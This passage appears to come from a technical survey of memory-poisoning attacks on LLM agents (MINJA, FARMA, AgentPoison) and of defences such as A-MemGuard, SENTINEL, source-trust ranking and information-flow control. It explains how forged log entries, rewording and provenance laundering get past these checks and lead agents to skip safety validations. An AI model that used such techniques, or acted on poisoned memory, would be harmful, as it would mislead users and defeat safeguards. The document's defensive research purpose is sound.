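*A-MemGuard* claims a reduction of over 95% in its original abstract and its later ICML abstract. These tests support that figure for retrieval on EHRAgent, but the reduction in the final result was smaller, at 64% to 94% on EHRAgent and 11% to 36% on StrategyQA.

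The final results may make the defence look less effective than it is. The EHRAgent percentages fit a test of 47 questions, which would mean that in the first row the poisoned entry got past the check once but the attack counted as successful 17 times. Presumably some of those were ordinary mistakes. On StrategyQA, a wrong "yes" caused by poisoning can't be distinguished from an ordinary error, and the final success rate was higher than the retrieval rate even without a defence.

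Wei and colleagues also tested MINJA on the question-answering agent. Attack success fell from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 63.3% to 23.3% with Llama. The effect varied between victim terms. With GPT-4o-mini, success fell from 70% to 10% for "water" but only from 80% to 70% for "patient".

One rival defence in this test resembles the filter in the original claim about moderation. It is a small classifier that Wei and colleagues trained on safe and harmful prompts from the development of Llama Guard. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success was 68.9% with the classifier and 66.7% without it. That agrees with the prediction that safety classifiers miss this kind of poison, but the classifier read at most 25 tokens of each entry, so it may often not have read the poisoned part. On EHRAgent, it also cut accuracy on harmless questions from 83.0% to 19.1%.

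On EHRAgent, A-MemGuard lowered accuracy on harmless questions by 11.7 points in one configuration and 9.7 in another, and changed it by less than two points in the other two. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used, from about 3,600 to 7,800.

#### The patient-swapping attack

A single line of code could stop the question-answering attack, and Wei and colleagues did not report testing against the version that swaps patients. *MAFIA* used A-MemGuard's official code for the GPT-5.4-mini check on retrieved entries, and the code did much worse in that test. Averaged over nine patient pairs, it flagged 68% of the poisoned entries and 43% of the harmless ones.

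Suppose half of the retrieved entries are poisoned. At those rates, poisoned entries would still make up about 36% of what the agent keeps:

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.57) ≈ 36%

The false alarms probably arise because harmless entries also differ from one another. An entry about one patient's weight and an entry about another patient's prescriptions lead to different tables and code, although both are correct.

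### When the majority is wrong or missing

Even if most entries in memory are harmless, most of the retrieved ones may be poisoned. If three of the four entries retrieved for a particular patient are poisoned, the correct one is the outlier.

Wei and colleagues found that raising K, the number of entries retrieved, from 2 to 8 cut AgentPoison's success rate on EHRAgent from 42.1% to 4.3%. This makes sense if the attacker has planted only a few entries, because the extra ones retrieved are then mostly harmless. But a MINJA attacker can leave dozens of entries about one patient, and a larger K might then just retrieve more of them.

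The check also needs at least two entries to compare, so when *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for a benchmark, its version skipped the check whenever there was only one record. A true update can also lose the vote. For example, if a hospital merges two files today, the first correct entry about the merger will contradict every older one.

*SMSR* (2026) instead compared the answer an agent gave using its memory with the answer the same model gave without it. If the two differed, the agent used the answer without memory. A single planted entry succeeded in only 3.8% of 450 trials. But the questions were about the policies of an invented company, which the model had no information about without the memory. The check would presumably also reject correct answers based on the company's real policies, which the memory is meant to supply.

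#### Comparing embeddings instead

Asking a model to compare reasoning paths takes a lot of computation, and *MEMSAD* points out that the agent must repeat it for each question, in an amount that grows with K. Wei and colleagues tried two methods that needed less computation because they compared embeddings of the paths. One measured each path's distance from the average, and at its best setting the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time. The other looked for paths outside any cluster and lowered attack success to 19.1%, but accuracy on harmless questions was then only 42.1%.

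*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a system that adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding, measures how the embedding responds, and gradually lowers the search rank of entries that seem unstable. Liu and colleagues report that DREAM reduces the success of trigger-phrase attacks by over 95% and runs up to 2.13 times as fast as A-MemGuard. They describe its results against injection attacks as competitive.

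DREAM's noise test uses the embedding of an entry's stored question, not its reasoning, so it can't distinguish an entry poisoned by MINJA from a harmless one with the same question. DREAM also adjusts each entry's rank by how useful it has been in later tasks, which could separate the two if the feedback is honest.

### Forging a record of past checks

An attacker who can write enough entries can try to make them the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* tested this in July 2026 with an attack called FARMA. It targets agents that keep records of their own decisions and use them to avoid repeating work. For example, an agent that has already validated a batch of patient data may reasonably skip a second validation. FARMA plants records of validations that never happened.

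The forged entries are written as neutral log records that an earlier stage has completed the check, with no instruction to skip anything. Keyword rules match words such as "skip", "ignore" and "bypass", but a record of finished work can be written without them. Adding the vocabulary of logs to the rules would also block genuine records.

The attacker first writes three such entries, then ten more that each cite the earlier ones as a growing record of successful runs. The extra entries make a search more likely to return forged records. Because they agree with one another, a consensus check can wrongly classify them as normal. A record of many runs may also persuade an agent that would ignore a single note.

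The researchers ran each task with an empty memory and again with a poisoned one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely in the first run and unsafely in the second.

| Agent and model | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard, simple rules | A-MemGuard, model as judge | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| EHRAgent, GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
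| EHRAgent, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering, GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 52% | 46% | not tested | 6% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 48% | 38% | not tested | 0% |

In this study, EHRAgent imports patient data instead of answering clinicians' questions. It chooses whether to import the data directly or validate it first, and the memory is the only evidence in its prompt. The question-answering agent also sees two passages of text, and the shopping agent also sees three product listings. This extra evidence probably explains why the attack worked only about half the time on those two agents.

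The 100% success rates against A-MemGuard are less informative than they look because the paper does not state how many genuine entries the poisoned memory contained. If there were few or none, A-MemGuard had no harmless majority to compare the forgeries with, and its failure follows from the set-up. The experiment confirms that the check fails when its main assumption is false, but it does not measure how many forged entries an attacker needs to defeat the check when the memory holds a realistic number of genuine ones.

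Flooding a memory may also leave evidence in its metadata, the data stored about each entry. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that this metadata reveals coordinated attacks, and they propose a detector that examines entries in batches.

#### Forged source labels

FARMA requires much more access than MINJA, whose attacker can only ask questions. A FARMA attacker writes directly into the memory, perhaps through a compromised plugin, a store that several agents share, or an insider's account. The attacker also labels each entry with the agent as its source and marks it as verified.

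Source labels wouldn't expose MINJA either, because the agent itself writes the poisoned entry. A label naming the agent as the author is accurate even though the claim came from the attacker, which makes this a case of provenance laundering.

Forged labels are easier to prevent, because a memory system can label each entry based on which component wrote it instead of accepting the label that comes with it. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested a related defence that accepts only entries with a valid cryptographic signature from an authorised writer. Forged records succeeded about as often as with no defence, because the attacker controlled a plugin that was allowed to write. The paper's conclusion that signing provides no protection is too broad, because a stricter rule could let only the agent's own software sign records of the agent's decisions, and a hijacked plugin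 would then fail the check.

### How SENTINEL looks for forged reasoning

The FARMA researchers also built a defence, SENTINEL, with five layers:

1. A keyword filter rejects entries with words such as "skip" or "bypass".
2. A labelling step assigns each entry a suspicion value based on its stated source: 0 for the agent or the system, 0.4 for tools and other outside sources, and 1 for unknown sources.
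3. A threshold rejects entries whose value is too high.
4. A second pattern search looks for phrases about avoiding checks or leaking data, and combines them with the suspicion value.
5. The Reasoning Guard scores entries that look like records of reasoning, wherever the attacker stored them.

The Reasoning Guard uses five signals, each between 0 and 1:

| Signal | What raises it |
|---|---|
| s₁, source | An entry from an outside source reads like the agent's own decision log |
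| s₂, count | An entry claims more earlier runs than the memory contains |
| s₃, phrases | Three or more stock phrases from forged logs appear together |
| s₄, perfection | An entry claims a perfect record over many runs |
| s₅, format | An entry opens in the same way as the forged templates |

The signals have equal weights:

F = 0.2 (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)

The guard rejects an entry if F is above 0.5. An entry that raises only two signals scores at most 0.4, so three have to be high at once, and a forged source label already keeps s₁ at zero. By these rules, the sample forgery in the paper should pass, because it doesn't mention a number of runs and so shouldn't raise s₂ or s₄. But the paper lists s₄ among the three signals that such an entry raises.

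The guard provided all the protection in the tests on EHRAgent. Attack success stayed at 0% when any other layer was removed, but returned to 100% when the guard was removed. The layers that use source labels therefore added no protection against an attacker who could forge the labels.

#### What the zeros allow

SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless records, of which the researchers wrote 26 by hand and collected 300 from agents with clean memories. If the true false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 326 independent records is (1 − p)³²⁶. Setting this to 5% gives

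p = 1 − 0.05^(1/326) ≈ 0.9%

So the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that saves 1,000 such records a day could lose about nine of them.

The 0% attack success on EHRAgent comes from 50 trials per model, and the paper's 95% interval goes up to 7.1%. For the shopping agent, the interval goes up to 11.4%, which fits 30 trials, not the stated 50. Even these upper limits are too low, because the trials weren't independent tests of different forgeries. The attacker drew every entry from a small pool of templates, and the researchers chose the phrases for s₃ by analysing those templates. The experiment therefore shows that SENTINEL detects the forgeries it was designed around.

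The researchers acknowledge this weakness. In a preliminary test, they paraphrased the forged entries with full knowledge of SENTINEL's patterns, and the guard gave no significant protection. They report no success rate for that test and leave the case of an attacker with full inside knowledge to future work.

### Rewording the forgeries

In August 2026, Rahman and Kim rebuilt the Reasoning Guard and measured how easily an attacker can get around it. They tested three kinds of agent modelled on those in the FARMA study.

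| Model | Original forgeries, no defence | Original forgeries, SENTINEL | Reworded forgeries, no defence | Reworded forgeries, SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 295 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 294 of 300 | 297 of 300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 133 of 300 | 133 of 300 |

SENTINEL stopped every original forgery and essentially none of the reworded ones. To rule out a lucky choice of wording, Rahman and Kim also gave a language model the list of signals and had it write new notes. On all three models, at least one note in the first batch of eight passed the guard and misled the agent. The successful notes were short, ordinary sentences.

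The study is a preprint, and it uses a reconstruction of SENTINEL, not the original code. But its result agrees with the preliminary test by SENTINEL's designers and is unsurprising given the scoring rule.

Rahman and Kim also report that SENTINEL disrupted 33% to 50% of legitimate operations. This differs from the 0 of 326 because their main test used three styles of genuine record, and SENTINEL rejected the one worded like a forgery. The 33% reflects their choice of styles and doesn't estimate how often a working agent would lose a record. Still, an agent whose genuine logs happen to be worded like forgeries could lose many of them.

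They also conclude that stronger models are easier to fool, because the reworded forgeries worked in nearly every trial with the GPT models but in only 44% of trials with the small Llama model. Three models are too few to establish this. When the language model wrote the notes, the more capable GPT-4o was harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, with 77% of the notes working compared with 100%.

#### Checking whether the step happened

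Rahman and Kim's own defence checks the agent's memory against a log instead of analysing its wording. The software that carries out the agent's actions keeps this log separately and records in it the safety steps it has run. When the agent tries to skip a step because its memory describes that step as done, the system looks for a matching event in the log. If it finds one for the same patient, product or source, it allows the skip. Otherwise it runs the step.

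Each log entry includes a code calculated from its contents, the previous entry's code and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't add a false event or change an old one unnoticed. With 1,000 events in the log, a check takes about 1.5 milliseconds.

No forgery succeeded against this defence in the trials, and the defence never blocked a skip that a real event supported. Both results follow almost directly from the rule, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software applies it correctly. An agent that always repeats every safety step is equally secure, but it gives up the time its memory was meant to save.

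The log protects only the decisions a developer has connected to it. Old events can also mislead, since a source that passed validation last year may have changed. In Rahman and Kim's description, the log records that a check ran but has no field for the result, so a developer would need to add one to prevent a failed validation from justifying skipping a later check.

For MINJA's bridging step, the log has nothing to look up, because the agent can act on that claim without skipping any safety step.

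## Experiments that rank memories by source

A memory system can use an entry's source when neither the entry's text nor an outside record shows whether it is true. Suppose an assistant finds two answers to the same question, one from its user and one from a web page. It has some reason to prefer the user's answer even if it can't check either. A system that works this way stores both entries and ranks them partly by source at retrieval.

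### What a source label measures

Karunanidhi's memory system Aegis, whose filter let in all 360 poisoned entries that stated false facts, gives each entry a trust level based on the channel it came through. Tool output, web pages and entries from other agents are untrusted, with a trust value of 0. Users' messages and system configuration are either internal (0.7) or privileged (0.85). A component may give its entries a lower trust level than its own, but not a higher one.

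The label depends on the channel an entry came through, not on whether the entry is true, so the system can assign it without knowing the right answer. But a true entry from a web page gets the same label as a false one. A web page can give the right train times, and users can misremember their own appointments.

### How far a label can move an entry

Aegis retrieves more entries than it needs and then reorders them by a score. For a question q and an entry m, two terms of the score matter here:

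score(m) = w_s · sim(q, m) + w_t · τ(m) + …

Here sim is cosine similarity, τ is the trust value, and w_s and w_t are their weights. The remaining terms cover the entry's past usefulness, its age and other data about its origin.

Compare an untrusted entry u with an internal entry i, and assume that the remaining terms are equal. The internal entry ranks higher if

w_s · sim(q, i) + 0.7 w_t > w_s · sim(q, u)

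Rearranging gives

sim(q, u) − sim(q, i) < 0.7 w_t / w_s

The left side is the untrusted entry's advantage in similarity. The right side is the largest advantage the source label can offset. Aegis shipped with w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60, so its limit was 0.105 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi also tested w_t = 0.35 and w_s = 0.45, which raise the limit to 0.245 / 0.45 ≈ 0.544.

The poisoned entries reused the questions' key words, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. The formula therefore predicts that the shipped weights will fail and the raised weights will put the genuine evidence first. Karunanidhi admits choosing the shipped weight by intuition, without doing this short calculation.

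### What the weights did to the poison

The test used the 120 questions from the filter experiment, with three poisoned entries for each. The poisoned entries were labeled untrusted, and the genuine conversations were labeled internal. The agent received the 15 top-ranked entries for each question.

| Memory | Accuracy | Utility retained | Share of poison among retrieved entries | Poison ranked first |
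|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned, source ignored | 30.0% | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned, shipped weights | 31.7% | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Poisoned, raised weights | 47.5% | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

With the shipped weights, the agent answered 38 questions correctly instead of 36. Karunanidhi compared the two set-ups question by question and found no significant difference (p = 0.80). The weights moved a genuine entry into first place for 13% of the questions, so the 0.32 figure is presumably an average. But all three poisoned entries stayed among the 15 that the agent received, and a language model reads the whole list.

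The raised weights produced a significant improvement (p = 0.0015), yet the memory still lost 44% of its value. The poison almost never ranked first, but the agent still received about 1.3 poisoned entries per question. An example shows why. Suppose a poisoned entry has a similarity of 0.90, the genuine evidence 0.58 and an unrelated remark by the user 0.30. At the raised weights, the two terms add up to:

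- genuine evidence: 0.45 × 0.58 + 0.245 = 0.506
- poisoned entry: 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405
- unrelated remark: 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.245 = 0.380

The poisoned entry ranks below the evidence but still above the unrelated remark. It would drop off the list only if the memory held 15 internal entries with similarities above about 0.36.

### When untrusted entries are harmless or true

In that experiment, every untrusted entry was poison, so the label alone identified the poison. Karunanidhi built two more versions of the memory to separate the label from the poison. In Corpus M, 18.7% of the entries were harmless conversation labeled untrusted, and another 1.2% were poison, so about 94% of the untrusted material was harmless. Corpus N had no poison, but the entries containing the answers were labeled untrusted.

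| Memory | Accuracy, source ignored | Accuracy, raised weights | Genuine evidence retrieved, source ignored | Genuine evidence retrieved, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus M: untrusted entries mostly harmless | 31.7% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Corpus N: true evidence untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% | 99.2% | 0% |

The result on Corpus M shows that the weights still help when most untrusted entries are harmless. But Karunanidhi took the harmless untrusted entries only from parts of the conversation that didn't contain the answer. Ranking untrusted entries lower therefore removed distractions as well as poison, without demoting any entry that contained the answer. For this reason, Karunanidhi treats 70.0% as an upper limit on the benefit.

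That may not fully explain why accuracy was 22.5 points higher than on the original poisoned memory with the same weights. Before the weights changed, the harmless untrusted entries filled only 6.6% of the retrieved list, or about one place in 15. Replacing one distracting entry per question seems a small change for such a large gain. The paper's results for Corpus M omit the share of poison in the list, a figure that could help explain the gain.

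On Corpus N, correct answers fell from 103 to 5. No entry containing an answer reached the agent for any of the 120 questions. Bhowmik's test of ordinary use could not have detected this drop, because none of its entries was labeled untrusted.

#### Why a penalty acts like a ban

At the raised weights, the label lowers an untrusted entry's score by 0.245 points relative to an internal entry's. That is more than half of the maximum 0.45 points that the similarity term can add for relevance.

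A true untrusted entry with a similarity of 0.70 to the question ranks below every internal entry with a similarity above about 0.16 (0.70 − 0.544). Each question had a memory of roughly 250 exchanges, and 15 of them needed to be only slightly related to the question to fill the list. An internal entry with a similarity above 0.46 ranks above any untrusted entry, because the untrusted one would need a similarity above the maximum of 1 to outrank it.

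Karunanidhi points out that an attacker could also exploit this by getting genuine information delivered through an untrusted channel, which can keep the agent from finding it. A cautious developer could cause the same failure by accident. For example, an airline might email a new departure time that the assistant reads through a tool. If the developer treats that tool's output as untrusted, the assistant may never retrieve the new time.

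On Corpus N, the agent declined to answer in over 96% of cases, which is usually better than confidently giving a false answer. Real memories will fall between the two corpora. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion, so an assistant with 10% of its evidence from untrusted sources would lose about 10% of its answers. This estimate comes from the scoring formula, not from a measurement.

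#### Could a weight in between work?

Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of score has no usable setting. A penalty large enough to overcome the attacker's advantage in similarity would also exclude true untrusted entries, because the gaps are about the same size in both cases. The argument is plausible, but the study tried only two pairs of weights. A margin of 0.34 would just cover the poison's average advantage. Whether it would also exclude true untrusted entries depends on how many internal entries are within 0.34 of them, which nobody measured. A different embedding model could also change the result.

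An intermediate setting would be fragile anyway. The attacker in this experiment wrote each false statement once and never tested it against the search. An attacker who tested many wordings could probably raise the advantage above 0.32, and the developer would then have to raise the penalty again.

*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports a clearer success for a memory score that includes provenance. Without the provenance term, injection success stayed near 80%, however many entries the attacker planted. With it, no attacks succeeded with anywhere from two to fifteen planted entries. This result follows from the design, because the term puts every injected entry below the trust threshold. The threshold would presumably also hold back true entries from the same source. Attackers regained some success when they made an entry look like the agent's own work.

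### A limit on untrusted places

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with a cap on how many retrieved entries may come from untrusted sources. Poisoned entries from those sources could not exceed the cap, however similar they were to the question. The best untrusted entries would still get a few places, so true evidence from a tool wouldn't disappear altogether. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this cap.

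The existing results suggest that a cap on entries from each source would have to be tight. The poison filled only three of the 15 places when the system ignored source, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would remove two of the three poisoned entries, but the agent would still receive one false answer along with the true one. If the poison and the true evidence both come from the web, the poison could take the only place, since its wording is closer to the question.

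Another possibility, which none of these experiments tested, is to separate memory by source and search the untrusted part only when the agent would otherwise decline to answer. On Corpus N, that would have triggered a second search for nearly every question. It would also expose the agent to poison on the subjects where its trusted memory has nothing to compare it with.

### Trust based on wording

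A system could instead estimate trust from the way a claim is worded. People tend to say "I think" or "if I recall" when they're unsure and "confirmed" when they're sure. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory called Nous that uses such clues. For each attribute, such as the database a project uses, Nous stores a probability for every value mentioned so far, rather than a list of separate statements. It updates these probabilities with each new statement.

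Each statement has a reliability r between 0 and 1. If only two values are possible, a true one V and a false one W, a statement that asserts W changes the odds as follows:

new odds of W against V = old odds × r / (1 − r)

A reliability of 0.96 multiplies the odds of W by 24, and a reliability of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. Below 0.5, the statement lowers the odds of the value it asserts.

This worked well when confidence matched correctness. In four such types of scenario, Singh's Nous memory always predicted the current value, while a memory that kept only the latest statement was right 67% of the time. In a fifth type, where the true statements were hesitant and the false ones confident, Nous was never right.

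An attacker can produce that fifth case at will by writing confidently. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, such as a claim that someone had "verified" the change of database, and Nous gave them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hesitant wordings. Singh acknowledges that this tested only Nous's scoring, with poison Singh had written, so it doesn't show how other content-based trust scores would do. But any score that depends only on the attacker's text has this weakness in principle.

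#### Taking the lower of two scores

Singh's remedy is to calculate the reliability as

r = min(source trust, content trust)

Wording can lower a memory's reliability but can't raise it above the trust assigned to its source. A confident claim with a wording score of 0.96, from a source with a trust of 0.2, gets a reliability of min(0.2, 0.96) = 0.2. A hesitant remark with a wording score of 0.25, from a source with a trust of 0.9, gets min(0.9, 0.25) = 0.25.

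In Singh's simulation, four trusted statements establish a true value, then an attacker repeats a false one through a source with a trust of 0.2. Each cell of the table shows attack success over 400 trials.

| Memory rule | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
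| Lower of source and content trust | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Repetition doesn't help the attacker against the last rule. Each false statement multiplies the odds of the false value by 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, so fifty of them strengthen the agent's belief in the true value. When Singh gave the poison the same source trust as the genuine statements, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection came from the source label, not the probability calculation.

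The defence worked at any volume for sources with a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. This matches the formula for two possible values. With n possible values, each repetition multiplies the odds of the false value by r (n − 1) / (1 − r), where r is the source's trust. With six values and a trust of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.25, so 50 repetitions would multiply the odds by about 70,000. An attacker might weaken the limit by first asserting several other false values. Singh doesn't report testing this.

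#### The cost to true corrections

The rule can't distinguish a false claim from a true correction that comes through the same channel. When Singh routed true corrections through a source with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Accuracy was 88% where conflicts were sparse and 21% where there were many false statements. Karunanidhi found the same problem on Corpus N, in a system with a quite different scoring rule.

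Singh also tried Nous in a small coding assistant. A false web claim that the project had moved to another database misled the assistant every time it used an ordinary memory, but never when it used Nous. When the web claim was a legitimate correction, the assistant answered wrongly with Nous and correctly with the ordinary memory.

These experiments are all synthetic, and Singh assigned the correct trust to each source by hand. Attack success went back to 100% in a simple case of provenance laundering, where a trusted tool repeated the attacker's claim and the claim took on the tool's high trust.

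### When the attacker is a legitimate user

Both systems are designed for poison that comes from a source that deserves less trust than the user. In MINJA, the attacker is a user, so Aegis's rules would label the attacker's messages as internal, just like the victim's. The difference in trust between the two would then be zero, and so would the margin. The ranking would depend on the other terms of the score, mainly similarity, on which MINJA's entries do well.

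Singh's rule has the same gap. A hospital would presumably assign its clinicians a trust value well above 0.5, and above 0.5 repetition helps an attacker who can plant many entries, as in MINJA.

Trusting "the user" makes sense in a private memory, where the user is the person the agent serves. In a shared memory, it means trusting everyone with an account. Each entry's label could instead name the account it came from. The agent could then rank a clinician's own entries above other people's, and an operator who discovered an attack could delete every entry from the account responsible. But ranking colleagues' entries lower undermines the reason for sharing them.

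Even when a label correctly identifies an honest colleague as the source of an entry, it doesn't show that the entry applies to someone else. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied shared memories without any attacker. In its example, one user tells a hospital agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this and later applies it to a different user who meant the calendar year.

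Yang and colleagues compared the agent's answers with and without the first user's entry. The entry changed 59.6% of the later answers on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU, and 57.4% for an agent in a Slack workspace. These rates show how readily an agent copies another person's assumptions, but not how often this happens in ordinary work, because they deliberately paired each entry with related questions that the agent had answered correctly without it.

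Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each interaction before storage to remove such local conventions. The rate fell from 57% to 6% in Slack, where the shared memory was conversation, but only from 71% to 33% on eICU, where it included code. Stored code can still follow a convention after the explanation of it has been removed.

### What separate memories would change

The most direct defence against poisoning by another user is to keep each user's memory separate. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory provider Mem0 tie each user's long-term memory to an identifier that no other user can access. An attacker who runs MINJA on such a system poisons only their own memory.

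*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) calls the intended property non-interference, meaning that one user's actions and data can't affect the agent's state for another user. A developer can give each user a separate store or keep one store and filter entries by owner. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites experiments in which either of these measures, or checking the owner after the search, stopped one user's entries from reaching another. Those experiments tested for leaks of private information, not poisoning, but MINJA's entries have to take the same path to a victim, so the measures should block them too.

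Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around separate memories by taking over a victim's account. This attack is much harder because the attacker needs access to every victim's account, while one ordinary account is enough to poison a shared memory for everybody. They didn't test account takeover, and they recommend separate memories in their closing statement on the paper's impact.

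Separating memories doesn't stop poison that arrives through the victim's own documents and tools. Karunanidhi's experiment used a separate private memory for each question, and the sleeper attack also works in a private memory. Gao and colleagues used a malicious tool to place instructions in a victim's isolated memory, although they aimed to extract data rather than mislead the user.

#### The loss from not sharing

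Separate memories also prevent agents from learning from other users' work. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, estimated this loss by comparing separate memories with ShareMem, which shares descriptions of how to do a task but keeps personal preferences private. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, ShareMem raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. This test favours sharing because its users had no experience of their own with the website. A small clinic with few records might be in a similar position, but an agent with plenty of relevant experience would gain less.

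Hu and colleagues also tested a version that shared preferences between users. It labelled other users' preferences by source, told the agent to treat them only as hints, and reserved places in the list for the current user's preferences. It is the closest existing test of a cap like Karunanidhi's, though it didn't include an attacker. The table gives scores out of 100 on MemoryCode, a benchmark that tests whether an agent follows a user's coding rules over many sessions.

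| Model | Separate memories | Procedures shared | Procedures and labelled preferences shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 66.41 | 69.32 | 67.38 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 78.37 | 78.53 | 77.21 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 56.24 | 57.63 | 50.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.07 | 69.01 | 62.98 |

Adding other users' preferences lowered the scores of all four models, and three of them scored worse than they did with separate memories. Labels and reserved places evidently didn't stop the agents from applying other people's rules.

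Sharing only procedures might also make MINJA harder to carry out. ShareMem instructs a language model to replace specific values with general descriptions before it shares an entry, which could remove a claim about patients A and B. But Hu and colleagues didn't test ShareMem against attackers, and a poisoned procedure, such as one that leaves out a safety check, contains no personal values to remove.

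## Formal results on tracking where a memory came from

A source label protects an agent only if it survives when the agent copies, summarises or repeats the labelled text. In Singh's simulation, text lost its label when a trusted tool simply echoed it. Computer scientists studied this kind of laundering in ordinary programs long before language models, in a field called information-flow control, which tracks how data from more and less trusted sources may mix.

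Three preprints from May to July 2026 apply its rules to agent memory. Their defences leave untrusted entries where the agent can find them, and check an entry's origin only when the agent is about to take a consequential action, such as making a payment. They block the action if an untrusted entry is the reason for it.

### The rule about combining sources

The strictest policy in information-flow control is noninterference, under which untrusted data may never influence trusted data. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden explain in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017) that this is too restrictive for most real systems. A password checker, for instance, has to use a guess typed by a stranger. Programs therefore include *endorsement*, a step that treats data as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it.

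Endorsement is dangerous if an attacker can influence what the program endorses. In a sealed-bid auction described by Cecchetti and colleagues, Bob adds 1 to Alice's sealed bid and submits the result as his own. The auctioneer endorses it, and Bob wins without knowing what Alice bid.

For agent memory, the basic rule is short. If the agent writes an entry m from sources s₁ to sₙ, and I is the integrity of each, then

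I(m) ≤ min(I(s₁), …, I(sₙ))

A summary of a web page can have no more integrity than the page. A note that combines ten web pages with a remark from the user is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy page. Raising the note's integrity requires a separate endorsement that the attacker does not control.

### Three ways to launder a source

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways to get around this rule in an agent:

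1. **The agent's own summary.** The agent rewrites an attacker's page as a note in its own words, and the note loses its link to the page.
2. **An echo through a trusted tool.** The attacker's claim goes into a tool that the agent trusts and comes back as that tool's output.
3. **Manufactured corroboration.** The attacker plants the same claim in several untrusted places, so that it appears to have independent support.

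The wording of the claim may hardly change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the damage as a loss of the claim's status: later steps can still read the claim but can't tell whether it is outside data, a user's preference or an authorised policy.

### What the theorem states

Louck ranks authority in three levels: untrusted < agent < trusted. A defence D gives each entry x a level D(x). Let T be any series of laundering steps. The defence is *malleable* if, for some x and some T,

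D(T(x)) > D(x)

In that case, laundering alone has raised the entry's authority. A non-malleable defence keeps D(T(x)) ≤ D(x) for every entry x and every series of steps T.

The security condition is about actions. An entry of untrusted origin may not authorise a consequential action unless at least k independent trusted principals support it, or the user has just approved that exact action. A principal is a person or system with its own authenticated identity, and k is normally 2. The theorem has three parts:

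- **Insufficiency.** A gate that decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that laundering can erase, is malleable and can violate the condition.
- **Necessity.** If the system does not bind each entry to its origin at writing time, the condition can fail.
- **Sufficiency.** The condition holds if authority follows the recorded origin and rises only through k independent principals or the user's approval.

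The first part takes the earlier argument about true and false redirections and extends it to derivation links. If a laundered note has the same text and links as an honest one, a gate that uses only text and links must treat the two alike. The system therefore has to record a note's origin when it writes the note.

As Louck states it, the first part is slightly too broad, because a gate that blocks every entry never raises any entry's authority. The result applies to gates that let some entries act, which are the only useful ones. It also shows only that some attack can get through, not that most will. Karunanidhi treats the result as a strong objection to provenance-based defences in general, including ranking by source.

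Despite its name, the necessity result applies only to this condition. Louck switched off the binding in a model of the system and found a violation. Any gate that enforces the condition exactly needs origin information, because the condition is about origins. But a hospital might choose a different condition, such as agreement with its patient database, which a gate can check without information about who made the claim.

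### What the computer checked

Louck described the system in TLA⁺, a language for modelling systems as sequences of states, and used a program called TLC to check every possible sequence. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2. With the full defence, TLC found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states. With a content-based gate, it found a three-step attack: writing an untrusted entry, paraphrasing it and acting on it.

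The sufficiency result is nearly true by definition, because the modelled gate allows an action exactly when the security condition permits it. The check still confirms that no order of writing, rewriting and endorsing bypasses the gate.

Louck used an inductive invariant, a property that every step preserves, to extend the result beyond three slots. TLC checked the invariant for the small model. Louck argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference, and left a fully mechanised proof for later work. A separate exhaustive test of the actual software covered 120 configurations and 64 sets of supporting principals.

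These results depend on assumptions that the proof does not establish. The monitor, the software that labels entries, must identify each entry's channel correctly. The attacker must be unable to forge labels, break the cryptography or control the user's approvals. The supporting principals must be independent, with separate identities, separate administration and no shared data source.

Louck tested the last assumption on three models by letting the attacker take over trusted principals. When k was 2, one compromised principal was not enough, but attacks with two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time. Attacks with two principals from the same provider also succeeded 67% of the time when the monitor counted them separately, but never when it counted them as one.

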